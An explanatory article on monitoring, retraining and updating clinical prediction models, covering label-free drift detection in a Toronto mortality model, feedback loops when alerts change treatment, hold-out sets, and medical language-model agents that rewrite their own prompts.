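The model is a recurrent neural network, like Duke's Sepsis Watch. Every 24 hours it estimates the probability that a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Its 91 inputs include laboratory results, blood transfusions and whether the patient came from a nursing home. The researchers trained it on records from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on records from 2019 and 2020.

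The paper's figure of 143,049 patients is probably a count of hospital stays, because a table of hospital encounters in the team's 2023 preprint, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment*, adds up to the same number. Some people may therefore appear in both the training and test records. About one in ten stays ended in death.

### A monitor that needs no outcomes

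The obvious way to notice that a model is getting worse is to compare its predictions with what happened. The researchers argue that this is too slow, because outcomes take time to reach the records and deaths are rare enough that a drop in performance can take months to show. Their monitor compares the patients instead:

1. It takes a reference group of earlier patients and a group of recent ones.
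2. It runs the model on both groups and keeps only the outputs. Several days of measurements for each patient shrink to a predicted risk, which makes the groups easier to compare.
3. It measures how far apart the two sets of outputs are, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
4. It calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups came from the same population. The usual method is to shuffle patients between the groups many times and see how often chance produces such a gap.
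5. It moves the 14-day window of recent patients forward by one day and repeats the test. A p-value below the chosen limit triggers retraining.

The statistic in step 3 uses a similarity score for each pair of patients, which is near 1 if the model gives them almost the same output and near 0 if the outputs are far apart:

MMD² = (average similarity between two earlier patients) + (average similarity between two recent patients) − 2 × (average similarity between an earlier and a recent patient)

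If the two groups have the same distribution of outputs, the three averages match and the result is about zero. The researchers picked this combination of summary and test after trying others on records they had altered, for example by adding random noise. They chose 14 days partly because the average stay was just under two weeks.

At one hospital, the monitor detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer (used to diagnose blood clots). With these shifts, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The researchers found no significant shift when they compared all pandemic patients with earlier ones, but the short moving window, which can catch brief changes that disappear in a longer average, showed one in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 wave.

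An alarm doesn't mean that the model has got worse. *CyclOps*, a 2022 abstract by the same team, describes a version of the monitor with a 60-day window, which flagged drift from April 2020 onwards. Over the first wave, the model's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, went up. This may just reflect more deaths, because AUPRC tends to rise when the outcome becomes more common. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) ran a related monitor on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the X-ray model's AUROC hardly changed.

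Small samples make these monitors insensitive. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of men among the patients, the monitor never came close to detecting the shift with 500 images, and with 4,000 images it detected the shift only when the increase reached 40%. The Toronto researchers got their best results with 1,000 encounters per test. At the cohort's average rate, the seven hospitals together would admit 1,000 patients in about four weeks, but the smallest would take about eight months.

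Those 1,000 stays would include roughly 100 deaths, which by the usual rule of thumb is just enough to check the model's performance directly. So the monitor's main advantage here is that it avoids the delay in recording outcomes. It would be more useful for X-rays, where an expert may have to label each image by hand.

### Moving the model between hospitals

Five of the hospitals are academic and two are community hospitals. Subasri and colleagues report that models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not in the other direction. In the preprint, a model trained at the community hospitals had an AUROC 4.0 points lower at the academic hospitals than on test patients from its own hospitals, on a scale where 100 is perfect ranking. A model trained at the academic hospitals lost 1.1 points at the community hospitals.

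These figures compare one model on two sets of patients, so they combine the effect of moving the model with any difference in how hard the patients are to rank. Adding the two drops cancels out that difference, because harder patients at the academic hospitals would increase one drop and reduce the other by the same amount. The sum is 5.1 points, which is how much worse the two moved models were, combined, than models trained at the receiving hospitals. How that total splits between the two depends on how well the locally trained models did. If they scored 1.45 points lower at academic hospitals than at community ones, each moved model was about 2.55 points worse than the local one.

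Patients at the academic hospitals may have been harder to rank. More of them had cancer, and the model trained on all seven hospitals had an AUROC of 0.77 for cancer, compared with 0.86 for circulatory disease. The academic hospitals also supplied more than twice as many stays for training, which may have made their model better everywhere. The researchers point to other differences, including more nursing-home patients at the community hospitals, which are in the suburbs. The study can't separate these explanations, so it's safer to conclude that moving the model reduced accuracy than that transfer works in only one direction.

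The researchers then compared training on all seven hospitals with training on only one type of hospital. Pooled training raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both types, while training only on community records raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals. The 0.01 difference at community hospitals is small compared with the standard deviations of the two gains, which were 0.04 for pooled training and 0.03 for community-only training. The findings also differ between versions of the study. In the preprint, Subasri and colleagues reported that pooled training made results at community hospitals worse.

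The risk was clearer with fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of records. In this study, fine-tuning changed only the network's final layer. As the researchers fine-tuned on more community data, performance at the academic hospitals consistently fell. A self-updating system shared by all seven hospitals could get worse at the academic hospitals in the same way if most of its new records came from the community hospitals, while tests on community hospital patients would show an improvement after each update.

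Fine-tuning a model for the right type of hospital helped everywhere except hospital 2, which did best with a model trained without hospital 3's data. The preprint suggests this may be because palliative-care patients died much more often at hospital 3, where 313 of their 363 stays (86%) ended in death. At hospital 2, which is in the suburbs and has a veterans' wing, 56 of 207 did (27%). If very ill patients have similar laboratory results at both hospitals, the same results imply quite different risks of death, and training on one hospital's records will make a model less accurate at the other. But the researchers compared several strategies at each of seven hospitals, so leaving out hospital 3's data may have come out best partly by chance.

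Adding diagnosis codes to the inputs cut the loss at the academic hospitals from 4.0 points to 0.9 and removed the loss at the community hospitals. The researchers still left the codes out of the main model because including them widened the performance gaps between diagnostic groups.

### When to retrain, and on what

In the retraining experiment, the software stepped through the period from March 2019 to August 2020 and updated the model whenever the monitor detected drift. Subasri and colleagues compared this with updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days and found that triggered updates worked better. They did not try a fixed interval longer than 60 days, so some of the benefit may have come from retraining less often, which a quarterly schedule would also achieve without a monitor.

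The best results came with a p-value limit of 0.01 and 1,000 encounters per test. The paper also reports that updating every 120 days with data from the previous 60 worked best, but the preprint describes the corresponding experiments differently. In the preprint, one setting is how many days of records to retrain on, and performance fell when this went much above 180. The other is how old the newest usable records can be, since recent outcomes may be missing, and a gap of up to 60 days did little harm. On that reading, the best model was retrained on about 120 days of records, the newest of which were up to 60 days old. A hospital copying the settings would need to know which description is right.

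The researchers appear to have chosen these settings on the same 18 months they used to report the final result, which would make the result look better than a hospital should expect. They also say that other tasks and datasets would need their own settings.

The researchers also tried retraining only on cases the model had predicted correctly, or only on those it had flagged as positive. Neither worked as well as retraining on every case. This matters for systems that learn from their own experience, because retraining only on correct predictions discards the cases that show where the model goes wrong.

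Training for longer at each update made the model worse over time. In the preprint, the researchers tried 1, 5 and 10 epochs, or passes through the data, and the decline appeared as the number rose. They attribute it to overfitting, in which the model learns chance patterns in the latest data, and to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data. Forgetting happens because old and new knowledge share the same weights. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the current records, and nothing stops it from increasing errors on records outside that data. Armstrong and Clifton (2022), in *Continual learning of longitudinal health records*, call forgetting a pervasive problem in clinical settings, because patients differ between populations and keep changing over time.

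A model retrained on patients from a lockdown could become less accurate on ordinary admissions, and testers would not see this until ordinary admissions returned. The Toronto records end in August 2020, too early to show much of this effect. Testers can check for it simply by running every new version on a fixed set of older cases as well as on recent ones. They should test each patient group separately, since retraining can help some groups and harm others.

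### The reported gain of 0.44

Subasri and colleagues report that triggered retraining beat a locked model during the pandemic by 0.44 in AUROC (standard deviation 0.02). If this is an average gain, it is very hard to believe. Even if the retrained model had ranked patients perfectly, the locked one would have scored only 0.56. If the retrained model scored a more realistic 0.85, the locked one would have scored 0.41, so it would usually have given higher risks to patients who survived than to those who died.

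No other result in the team's work suggests such a collapse. The effects of pooled and hospital-type training were around 0.04 or 0.05. The largest drop reported for any diagnostic group was 0.26, and it followed a change in blood testing, not the pandemic. The *CyclOps* abstract shows the AUPRC rising in the first wave, and the preprint says that retraining improved performance but not by how much.

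The accompanying figure's caption describes changes in AUROC relative to the locked model, with dashed lines marking the average for each period. The number could be a misprint for 0.044, which would fit the other gains. It could also mean 0.44 of a percentage point (0.0044), in which case retraining made almost no difference, or it could be a peak from a single 14-day window. The text doesn't give either model's AUROC for this period, so the correct reading is unclear.

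The small standard deviation presumably measures how much results varied over five training runs with different random starting weights. It gives little indication of how they would vary with other patients or hospitals, so it doesn't make the number more believable. The study is reasonable evidence that retraining can help, but it doesn't establish by how much.

### Why replay suits a predictor

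The retraining experiment is a retrospective replay. On each simulated day, the software uses only records that would have been available by then. It scores that day's patients, runs the monitor and retrains if necessary.

Replaying past records works well here because the model only makes predictions. Each record already shows whether the patient died, and that outcome doesn't depend on which version is being tested. Testers can compare a hundred versions on the same patients without putting anyone at risk. The comparison is reliable only if the model didn't influence those patients' care, as live sepsis alerts can.

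Even for a predictor, a replay can overstate the benefit of retraining. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts*, a study of financial systems carried out with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, criticises tests of drift-triggered retraining for ignoring the time between detecting drift and deploying a new model. Banks and hospitals both need that time for quality checks and manual validation. The Toronto replay allowed for the delay before outcomes were known, but apparently put each retrained model into use immediately. If a hospital took two months to check an update triggered in April 2020, it could not use the new version until June, so any improvement the replay showed for April and May would not have occurred in practice.

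### Replay for a system that acts

Besides making predictions, many self-updating systems send messages, order tests or call other software. Stored records don't show what would have happened if a new version had acted differently in the same case.

Importance weighting, the basic method of off-policy evaluation, partly gets around this. It gives more weight to the records in which the old version happened to do what the new version would do more often:

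estimated value = average over records of (new version's probability of the recorded action ÷ old version's probability of it) × outcome

Suppose software decides, for one kind of patient, whether to order a repeat blood test or call a doctor at once. In 1,000 stored cases, the old version chose at random, ordering the test 80% of the time. The new version would order it 30% of the time.

| | Repeat test | Call a doctor |
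|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | 800 | 200 |
| Good outcomes | 480 (60%) | 150 (75%) |
| Old version's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New version's probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weight | 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 | 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 |

The old version had a good outcome in 630 of 1,000 cases, or 63%. The estimate for the new one, made without trying it on any patients, is (480 × 0.375 + 150 × 3.5) ÷ 1,000, or 70.5%.

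Suppose that the old version called a doctor in only 1% of cases, and the new version would do so in 90%. Suppose that both actions lead to a good outcome 60% of the time, so the new version is no better than the old. The records contain 990 tests, each with a weight of about 0.1, and ten calls, each with a weight of 90. If six of the ten calls ended well, the estimate is correct, at 60%. If eight did, it is 78%, and if four did, it is 42%. Chance alone would produce an error of at least 18 percentage points about a third of the time.

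The effective sample size, a standard measure of this problem, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. The 1,000 records are equivalent to about 390 equally weighted ones in the first example and about 12 in the second. Steingrimsson and colleagues' method of reweighting one site's test cases to match another site's patients has the same weakness, because a few records may have to represent most of the new site's patients.

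If the old version never called a doctor, its records contain no calls to weight. A program that averaged the existing records anyway would give the new version a value of 6%, because it would count the 90% of cases in which the new version calls as zero. Such missing records are common because software with fixed rules always takes the same action in the same circumstances. Long tasks are also difficult because the weights multiply at every step. A record of five decisions, each with a weight of 3.5, gets a total weight of about 525.

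The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If nurses made the old decisions and called a doctor mainly for patients who looked unwell in ways they didn't write down, calling would appear less effective than it is. Choosing actions at random, as in the example, rules this out, but few hospitals do so.

Replay is therefore least reliable for the updates that change a system's behaviour most. It can help testers approve small changes, such as a slightly different balance between two common actions. If a version prefers rare or new actions, testers need other evidence, such as results from a sandbox or supervised use.

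### Changes that a label-free monitor misses

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Concept drift affected EuroSCORE when heart surgery became safer.

The Toronto monitor can't detect concept drift by itself. Between updates, the model's output is a fixed function of a patient's inputs, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of outputs does too. Suppose the model predicts 100 deaths among 1,000 patients and a new treatment cuts actual deaths to 60. If patients have the same test results as before, the monitor has nothing to detect, although the model now overestimates deaths by two-thirds. A more dangerous infection with familiar early signs would make the model underestimate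 deaths. The monitor can also miss some changes in inputs, because it looks only at predicted risks. If a hospital gains cancer patients and loses heart patients with the same predicted risks, the monitor detects no change.

Detecting concept drift requires outcome data. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that keeps a calibration curve up to date and looks for growing disagreement between predicted and observed risks. It would detect the effect of the new treatment only after enough outcomes had arrived. The two monitors complement each other because the first gives early warning of changes in the patients, while this one later checks whether the predictions still hold.

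False alarms also matter when an alarm leads directly to retraining. The Toronto simulation covers 550 days, so a daily test with a significance threshold of 0.01 would be expected to raise five or six false alarms if nothing had changed. This is one reason repeated testing needs stricter statistical rules.

A real shift may not call for retraining either. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts and found that most institutions monitored their AI tools in an ad hoc way. One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. A monitor like Toronto's might have caught the fault much sooner. But if it had triggered automatic retraining, the model would have learned from the wrong results, and its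 predictions would have become less reliable once someone repaired the laboratory system. A broken data feed and a pandemic can produce the same result on a two-sample test, so someone has to find the cause of the alarm before retraining starts.

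## Retraining that changes who is helped and what is learned next

The Toronto researchers judged their retrained models mainly by average performance, but an update can change the predictions for many patients without changing the average. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes in a model that predicts severe high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes.

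The data came from four public US datasets, with 496 participants under 20 and about 11,300 patient-weeks of glucose sensor readings. A logistic regression model classifies each week as high or low risk. A week is high risk if it has more than three severe episodes, each with glucose above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

The researchers divided each dataset into six batches in time order, with each participant in a single batch, and compared four policies:

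- No retraining keeps the first version.
- Last-batch retraining uses only the newest batch.
- Subset retraining uses a random sample of all earlier records, about as large as one batch.
- Cumulative retraining starts afresh on all earlier records.

Software applied each policy to stored records, and nobody approved individual versions. The experiment therefore resembles self-updating, except that people chose the policies and no prediction affected a patient's care.

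### Which predictions change

Bilionis and colleagues tested each version on the next batch, as in live use. They also tested each one on the same tenth of the participants, to keep the difficulty of the patients constant across versions. They used three kinds of measure besides the AUROC.

The flip rate is the share of predictions that switch between high and low risk from one version to the next. Self-consistency describes how much a prediction depends on chance variation in the training data. To measure it, the researchers trained the model repeatedly on random resamples of the same records and checked how often the resulting models agreed about each patient. A value of 1 means they always agreed, and 0.5 means they split evenly. A related score, arbitrariness, is higher when the models disagree more.

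For gaps between groups, they looked at the difference in sensitivity between, for example, boys and girls. A gap of 0.16 means that the model catches 16 percentage points more of the high-risk weeks in one group than in the other. In this table, the ranges cover the four group comparisons:

| Retraining | AUROC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by caregiver's education | Gap by family income | Arbitrariness |
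|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59–0.62 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Last batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Subset | 0.64–0.65 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Cumulative | 0.64–0.65 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07–0.08 |

Cumulative retraining did best overall, but subset retraining had nearly the same AUROC with far fewer records. The datasets average about 124 participants, so a batch contains only about 20. A random sample of the same size from several batches includes many more children, which probably explains why subset retraining beat last-batch retraining. The extra records in cumulative retraining seem to have made predictions more stable rather than more accurate.

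Keeping the first version wasn't always the worst choice, and its AUROC was about the same as with last-batch retraining. In the table, last-batch retraining had wider gaps between groups than cumulative retraining for age, education and income, but the smallest gap of any approach for sex. Compared with no retraining, only the age gap was wider. These results only partly support the paper's claim that last-batch retraining consistently widened the gaps. With about 20 participants in a batch, one or two children can shift any of these figures.

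Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. In a separate comparison, pairs of models that performed almost equally well disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions. An update can therefore change which families receive a warning even when accuracy stays almost the same.

Some groups had less stable predictions than others. Bilionis and colleagues called a participant's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped between versions. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of participants from lower-income homes and 3.6% of the rest. They were also unstable for 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys, a difference of only about two girls if half the participants were female.

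These changes matter for transfer because gains and losses that cancel out at one site can add up to a loss at another with a different case mix. Before moving a version to such a site, testers can list the flipped predictions and check which groups they affect and how many are now wrong.

Updates that add a new kind of data carry a similar risk. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) used 78,475 emergency-department visits to simulate three updates that gave the model data only some patients had. When the new data improved prediction, patients without it moved down the alert list, and their ranks changed more than under ordinary retraining. The effect didn't appear with gradient-boosted trees, so it may depend on the type of model. A hospital that rarely collects the new data might get fewer alerts after such an update, even though its patients were no healthier.

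These checks require developers to know and report who their patients are. *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that 84% of 390 clinical AI studies published in 2020 and 2021 did not report race or ethnicity, and only 9% mentioned any plan for updating the model.

### Making no prediction for unfamiliar cases

Bilionis and colleagues also tried abstention, in which the system makes no prediction for a case unlike its training data and refers it to a clinician. Their software measures the average distance between a new case and the most similar training cases, and withholds the prediction if that distance exceeds a limit. They chose the limit so that the system would abstain in at most about 5% of cases.

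In several datasets, the patients affected had higher flip rates than the others, so the distance measure picked out predictions worth doubting. Abstention slightly raised the AUROC and narrowed the gaps between income groups in one dataset, but in another the AUROC hardly changed and the sensitivity gap between age groups grew. Abstention also gave some groups less help from the model. Among participants from lower-income homes, 8.4% went without a prediction in more than a tenth of their weeks, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income homes.

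If the limit is a fixed distance, staff at a new site with unfamiliar patients will see many withheld predictions and can infer that the training data didn't cover the people they treat. If the software keeps adjusting the limit to hold abstentions at 5%, staff get no such warning, and most of the unfamiliar patients still receive predictions.

### When treatment hides the risk

Flips and group gaps can arise even when the training records describe patients' risks correctly. Once a model influences treatment, the records become misleading about those risks.

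Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have a warning sign such as falling blood pressure. Without extra treatment, 300 of those 1,000 and 180 of the other 9,000 would deteriorate. Version 1 of a model correctly gives patients with the sign a 30% risk, and it raises an alert when the predicted risk is 15% or more. Staff act on 80% of alerts, and treatment prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations among the patients they treat.

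1. Staff treat 800 of the 1,000 patients. Of these, 240 would have deteriorated, and treatment saves 180 of them.
2. The records show 120 deteriorations among the 1,000 patients, or 12%.
3. Version 2, trained on these records, gives patients with the sign a 12% risk, so it raises no alert.
4. Staff no longer give the extra treatment, and 300 patients deteriorate, 180 more than under version 1.

Tests on the hospital's recent records would favour version 2, because its predicted risk of 12% matches the rate in the records, while version 1 appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two and a half. Version 1 identifies patients at risk as well as before, but its apparent positive predictive value has fallen from 30% to 12%, and its apparent sensitivity from 62.5% (300 of 480) to 40% (120 of 300). The update would therefore pass both a retrospective replay and a silent run. The silent run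 would miss the harm because staff would still be treating patients in response to version 1's alerts, and the harm would begin only when version 2 went live.

If the hospital then retrained on only the newest records, version 3 would learn the 30% risk again and bring back the alerts, and the cycle would repeat. Cumulative retraining, which keeps the older records, slows this down. If each round adds as many patients as the original training data, the estimated risk falls to 21% after one round and below 15% after the sixth. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing models, describes a study of feedback loops that also found retraining on the full history more robust than updating on recent data.

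Statisticians had already described this problem when *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) estimated its size in intensive care. The study simulated using models on 130,000 admissions to two health systems, in New York and Boston, and varied how often clinicians followed a model and how well their interventions worked. After a single retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, so it would raise more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths.

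Vaid and colleagues also simulated a hospital that introduced a model for kidney injury and later trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, so one model can damage the training data for another that predicts something different. When the hospital used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every situation. They advise developers to simulate a model's updating strategy at each site that will use it, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). But the simulation's results depend on how often staff follow the model and how well treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

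In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) later showed how far apparent and true performance can diverge. They started with a published model that had an AUROC of 0.86 and simulated staff treating more of the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and effective, the apparent AUROC fell to 0.24, although the model's predictions hadn't changed. It fell below 0.5 because flagged patients ended up doing better than the others. Real treatments are rarely that successful, but a smaller drop could still mislead a hospital that retrains whenever measured performance falls. The hospital might retrain just when the alerts were preventing the most harm.

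A feedback loop can also make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance. They don't get the machine, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this situation mathematically, and adds that a model which ranks patients less well after release may be helping them. A rise or fall in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, therefore doesn't show whether they are better off.

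### Sites that act on alerts and sites that ignore them

Hospitals respond to alerts differently. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that staff who get too many vague alerts start to override them or switch them off. Suppose a second hospital has the same patients and version 1 as the first, but its staff act on only 20% of alerts.

| | Acts on 80% of alerts | Acts on 20% of alerts |
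|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations prevented | 180 | 45 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 12% | 25.5% |
| Patients with the warning sign after local retraining | No alert | Alert |

The model appears to perform twice as well at the less responsive hospital, although it does only a quarter as much good there. If each hospital retrains the model on its own records, the alerts will stop at the hospital that responds to them and continue at the other.

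The responsive hospital's version 2 would also transfer badly. At a third hospital with similar patients and no earlier alerts, it would predict a 12% risk for patients whose actual risk was 30%. Reweighting the responsive hospital's records wouldn't help, because its patients got extra treatment that similar patients elsewhere did not.

*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives a general form of this result. It proves limits on how wrong a retrained model can be, based on the share of people whose data change in response to predictions. The more a model changes its own training data, the harder it is to generalise from them. A hospital that ignores most alerts therefore happens to produce better training data, but it may also be short of staff or differ in other ways, so developers can't simply treat it as a control group.

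### What it costs to break the loop

The EU's AI Act will require makers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning, but every available method has an ethical or practical drawback.

The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom staff don't see the model's output. Developers then retrain only on those patients' records. In the example, the hospital could withhold alerts from 100 of the 1,000 patients with the warning sign. About 30 would deteriorate, giving an estimated risk of 30% (95% confidence interval roughly 21% to 39%), so version 2 would keep the alert. But alerts would have spared 18 of those 30 patients. That is far fewer than the 180 extra deteriorations expected if version 2 dropped the alert, although all the harm from withholding alerts would fall on patients in the hold-out set.

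*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose patients for a hold-out set. Random selection gives the least biased records, but asking for consent would introduce bias because the people who agree will differ from those who refuse. Selecting whole hospitals or areas gives neighbours the same care, but it makes care depend on where patients live and may produce an unrepresentative group. Relying on volunteers respects patients' choices but biases the next version of the model.

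Whether a hold-out set is defensible also depends on what the model predicts. Chislett and colleagues think one might be acceptable for SPARRA, which estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners see the scores monthly and consider them alongside much other information, so withholding a score is unlikely to do immediate or serious harm. For Epic's sepsis model, they call a hold-out set a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because patients could die without an alert. Yet feedback loops that make a model underestimate risk also do the most damage in models of this kind.

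A hospital could instead switch the alerts off for everyone for a few weeks. All patients would get the same care, but the period might coincide with a flu outbreak or a change in staffing. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* similarly notes that before-and-after comparisons can't separate a model's effect from other trends.

Recording what staff do in response to each prediction puts no patient at risk. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking everyone whose care a prediction has influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues want hospitals to measure how consistently clinicians follow a model, because a high rate could explain why the model seems to be getting worse. But a doctor often can't say how much a score influenced a decision. Chislett and colleagues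 add that most UK health services lack the systems to record such interventions.

Treatment records are also easy to misuse. If developers dropped treated patients from the training data, and staff had treated the sickest first, the warning sign would look safer in the remaining patients than it is. Ansari and colleagues explain that adding treatment to the model as an input can also backfire, because treated patients tend to be sicker and the model may learn that treatment raises the risk.

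Causal adjustment tries to estimate what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues derive this correction:

true positive predictive value = observed value − (model's effect on the outcome rate ÷ share of patients with alerts)

In the example, the model prevented 180 deteriorations among 10,000 patients, so it changed the outcome rate by −1.8 percentage points. Alerts went to 10% of patients, and the observed value is 12%. The corrected value is 12% − (−1.8% ÷ 10%), or 30%, which matches the true value.

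But the hospital can't observe the effect of −1.8%. It has to estimate how much treatment lowers a patient's risk (22.5 percentage points here) and multiply that by the extra share of patients treated (8%). As in off-policy evaluation, unrecorded reasons for treating sicker patients would bias this estimate. If the hospital estimated 12.5 points instead, the corrected value would be only 22%. The correction worked well in the researchers' simulations, but it assumes that each patient gets one prediction and that the model influences staff only through alerts. It therefore doesn't suit Epic's model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes.

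Randomised trials avoid the problem of unrecorded reasons, but they can take years, and by then the tested version may be out of date. *Just Trial Once* (2025) proposes estimating outcomes under a new version from an earlier trial, using patients for whom the old and new versions would recommend the same action. This requires an assumption about how outcomes depend on a model's accuracy, presumably because staff may respond differently to a model they trust more.

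*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a way to evaluate alerts without withholding the intervention from patients who qualify for it. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below, who are nearly alike except that only the first group qualifies. This shows whether the alerts help patients near the threshold, but provides little evidence about those at much higher risk. Updates complicate the comparison because earlier patients' outcomes change the model or the threshold, which affects who gets treated later. The method handles this only if updates are infrequent or gradual, so it would be harder to apply to a system that changed itself substantially every few days.

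## Clinical agents that rewrite their own prompts and memory

A hospital needs hundreds or thousands of new records to retrain a risk model, but an agent built on a language model can change its behaviour after a single case because it only has to change text. It adds a note, rewrites an instruction or saves a small program for next time, while the model's weights stay the same.

Several research groups have built medical agents that rewrite their own prompts and memory, and tested them on stored records or simulated patients. Software wrote and applied the changes without anyone approving each one, so they are closer to true self-updates than Epic's revision was.

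### How an agent learns without retraining

The details vary, but an agent that learns from its cases usually goes through these steps:

1. The agent works through a case and keeps a log of what it asked, which tests it ordered and what it concluded.
2. A person, a known answer or another language model scores the result.
3. A language model reads the log and the score and writes a lesson, often in the form "if you see this, do that".
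4. The software stores the lesson with a short description of the kind of case it came from.
5. When a new case arrives, the software finds lessons from similar cases and pastes a few of them into the model's instructions.

Agents can also edit their workflow, the sequence of steps they follow on a task. *Work Agents* (2026) gives three examples: GEPA refines prompts using logs of earlier runs, AFlow searches for better arrangements of model calls, and Meta-Harness rewrites the code around the model.

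Testers can check an edit to the standing prompt more easily than a stored lesson, because the edit can affect every case and a problem may show up quickly. A stored lesson affects only the cases for which the software retrieves it, so a bad one could go unused for months.

Lessons can also contain local habits. Suppose an agent at a US hospital is slow to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and stores this rule: "If a patient with diabetes is vomiting and glucose is above 250, page the on-call endocrinologist before ordering more tests."

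The threshold of 250 is in milligrams per decilitre, the unit US laboratories use. Many other countries report glucose in millimoles per litre, where the same threshold is about 13.9. An agent that applied the rule literally there would not page anyone about a reading of 20, which is dangerously high but less than 250. The rule also requires an endocrinologist on call. At a small hospital without one, the agent might hold back urgent tests while it waited for a reply.

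Testers at the first hospital would find nothing wrong, because all their records use the same unit and their patients all have access to the same specialist. A good language model might notice the mismatch at the second hospital, but nobody should count on it. One advantage of the rule over a change in weights is that a doctor can read it and add the missing unit.

### Seven rounds of prompt editing

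*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that rewrites its own instructions for finding symptoms in clinical notes. Clinicians had labelled 400 notes for shortness of breath (present in 23%), chest pain (12%) and the "brain fog" of long COVID (3%). The agent used 200 notes for development, and the researchers kept the other 200 for validation.

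The software, called Pythia, gives one language model several roles. The model first classifies every development note. If sensitivity or specificity is below its target, the model explains each error that lowered that measure and uses the explanations to write a new prompt. The first prompt contained only the name of the symptom, and the researchers ran seven rounds for each symptom.

They measured performance mainly with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores the notes that the system correctly leaves alone:

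F1 = 2 × correct alerts ÷ (2 × correct alerts + false alerts + missed cases)

Pythia already had a form of rollback. If F1 on the development notes fell after an edit, the software went back to the previous prompt and used the failed one as an example of what to avoid. Even so, all three symptoms ended with a lower F1 on the validation notes than they started with:

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1 in round 1 | F1 in round 7 | Best F1 in any round |
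|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) |

For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1 and 0, and the system found no cases in rounds 3 and 6. An edit meant to reduce false alarms made the prompt too strict, the next edit loosened it too much, and the swings grew. Cagan and colleagues conclude that instability is worse for rarer symptoms. That fits the swings in sensitivity but not the drops in F1, which were 45% for shortness of breath and only 17% for chest pain, the rarer symptom.

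Only six of the 200 validation notes mentioned brain fog, judging by the published scores, so the system's accuracy was still 95% to 97% in the rounds when it found none of them.

Having so few cases probably explains much of the instability too. The agent rewrote its instructions using the development notes, which also contained only about six cases of brain fog. To get the 100 cases that validation usually needs, the researchers would have had to label more than 3,300 notes.

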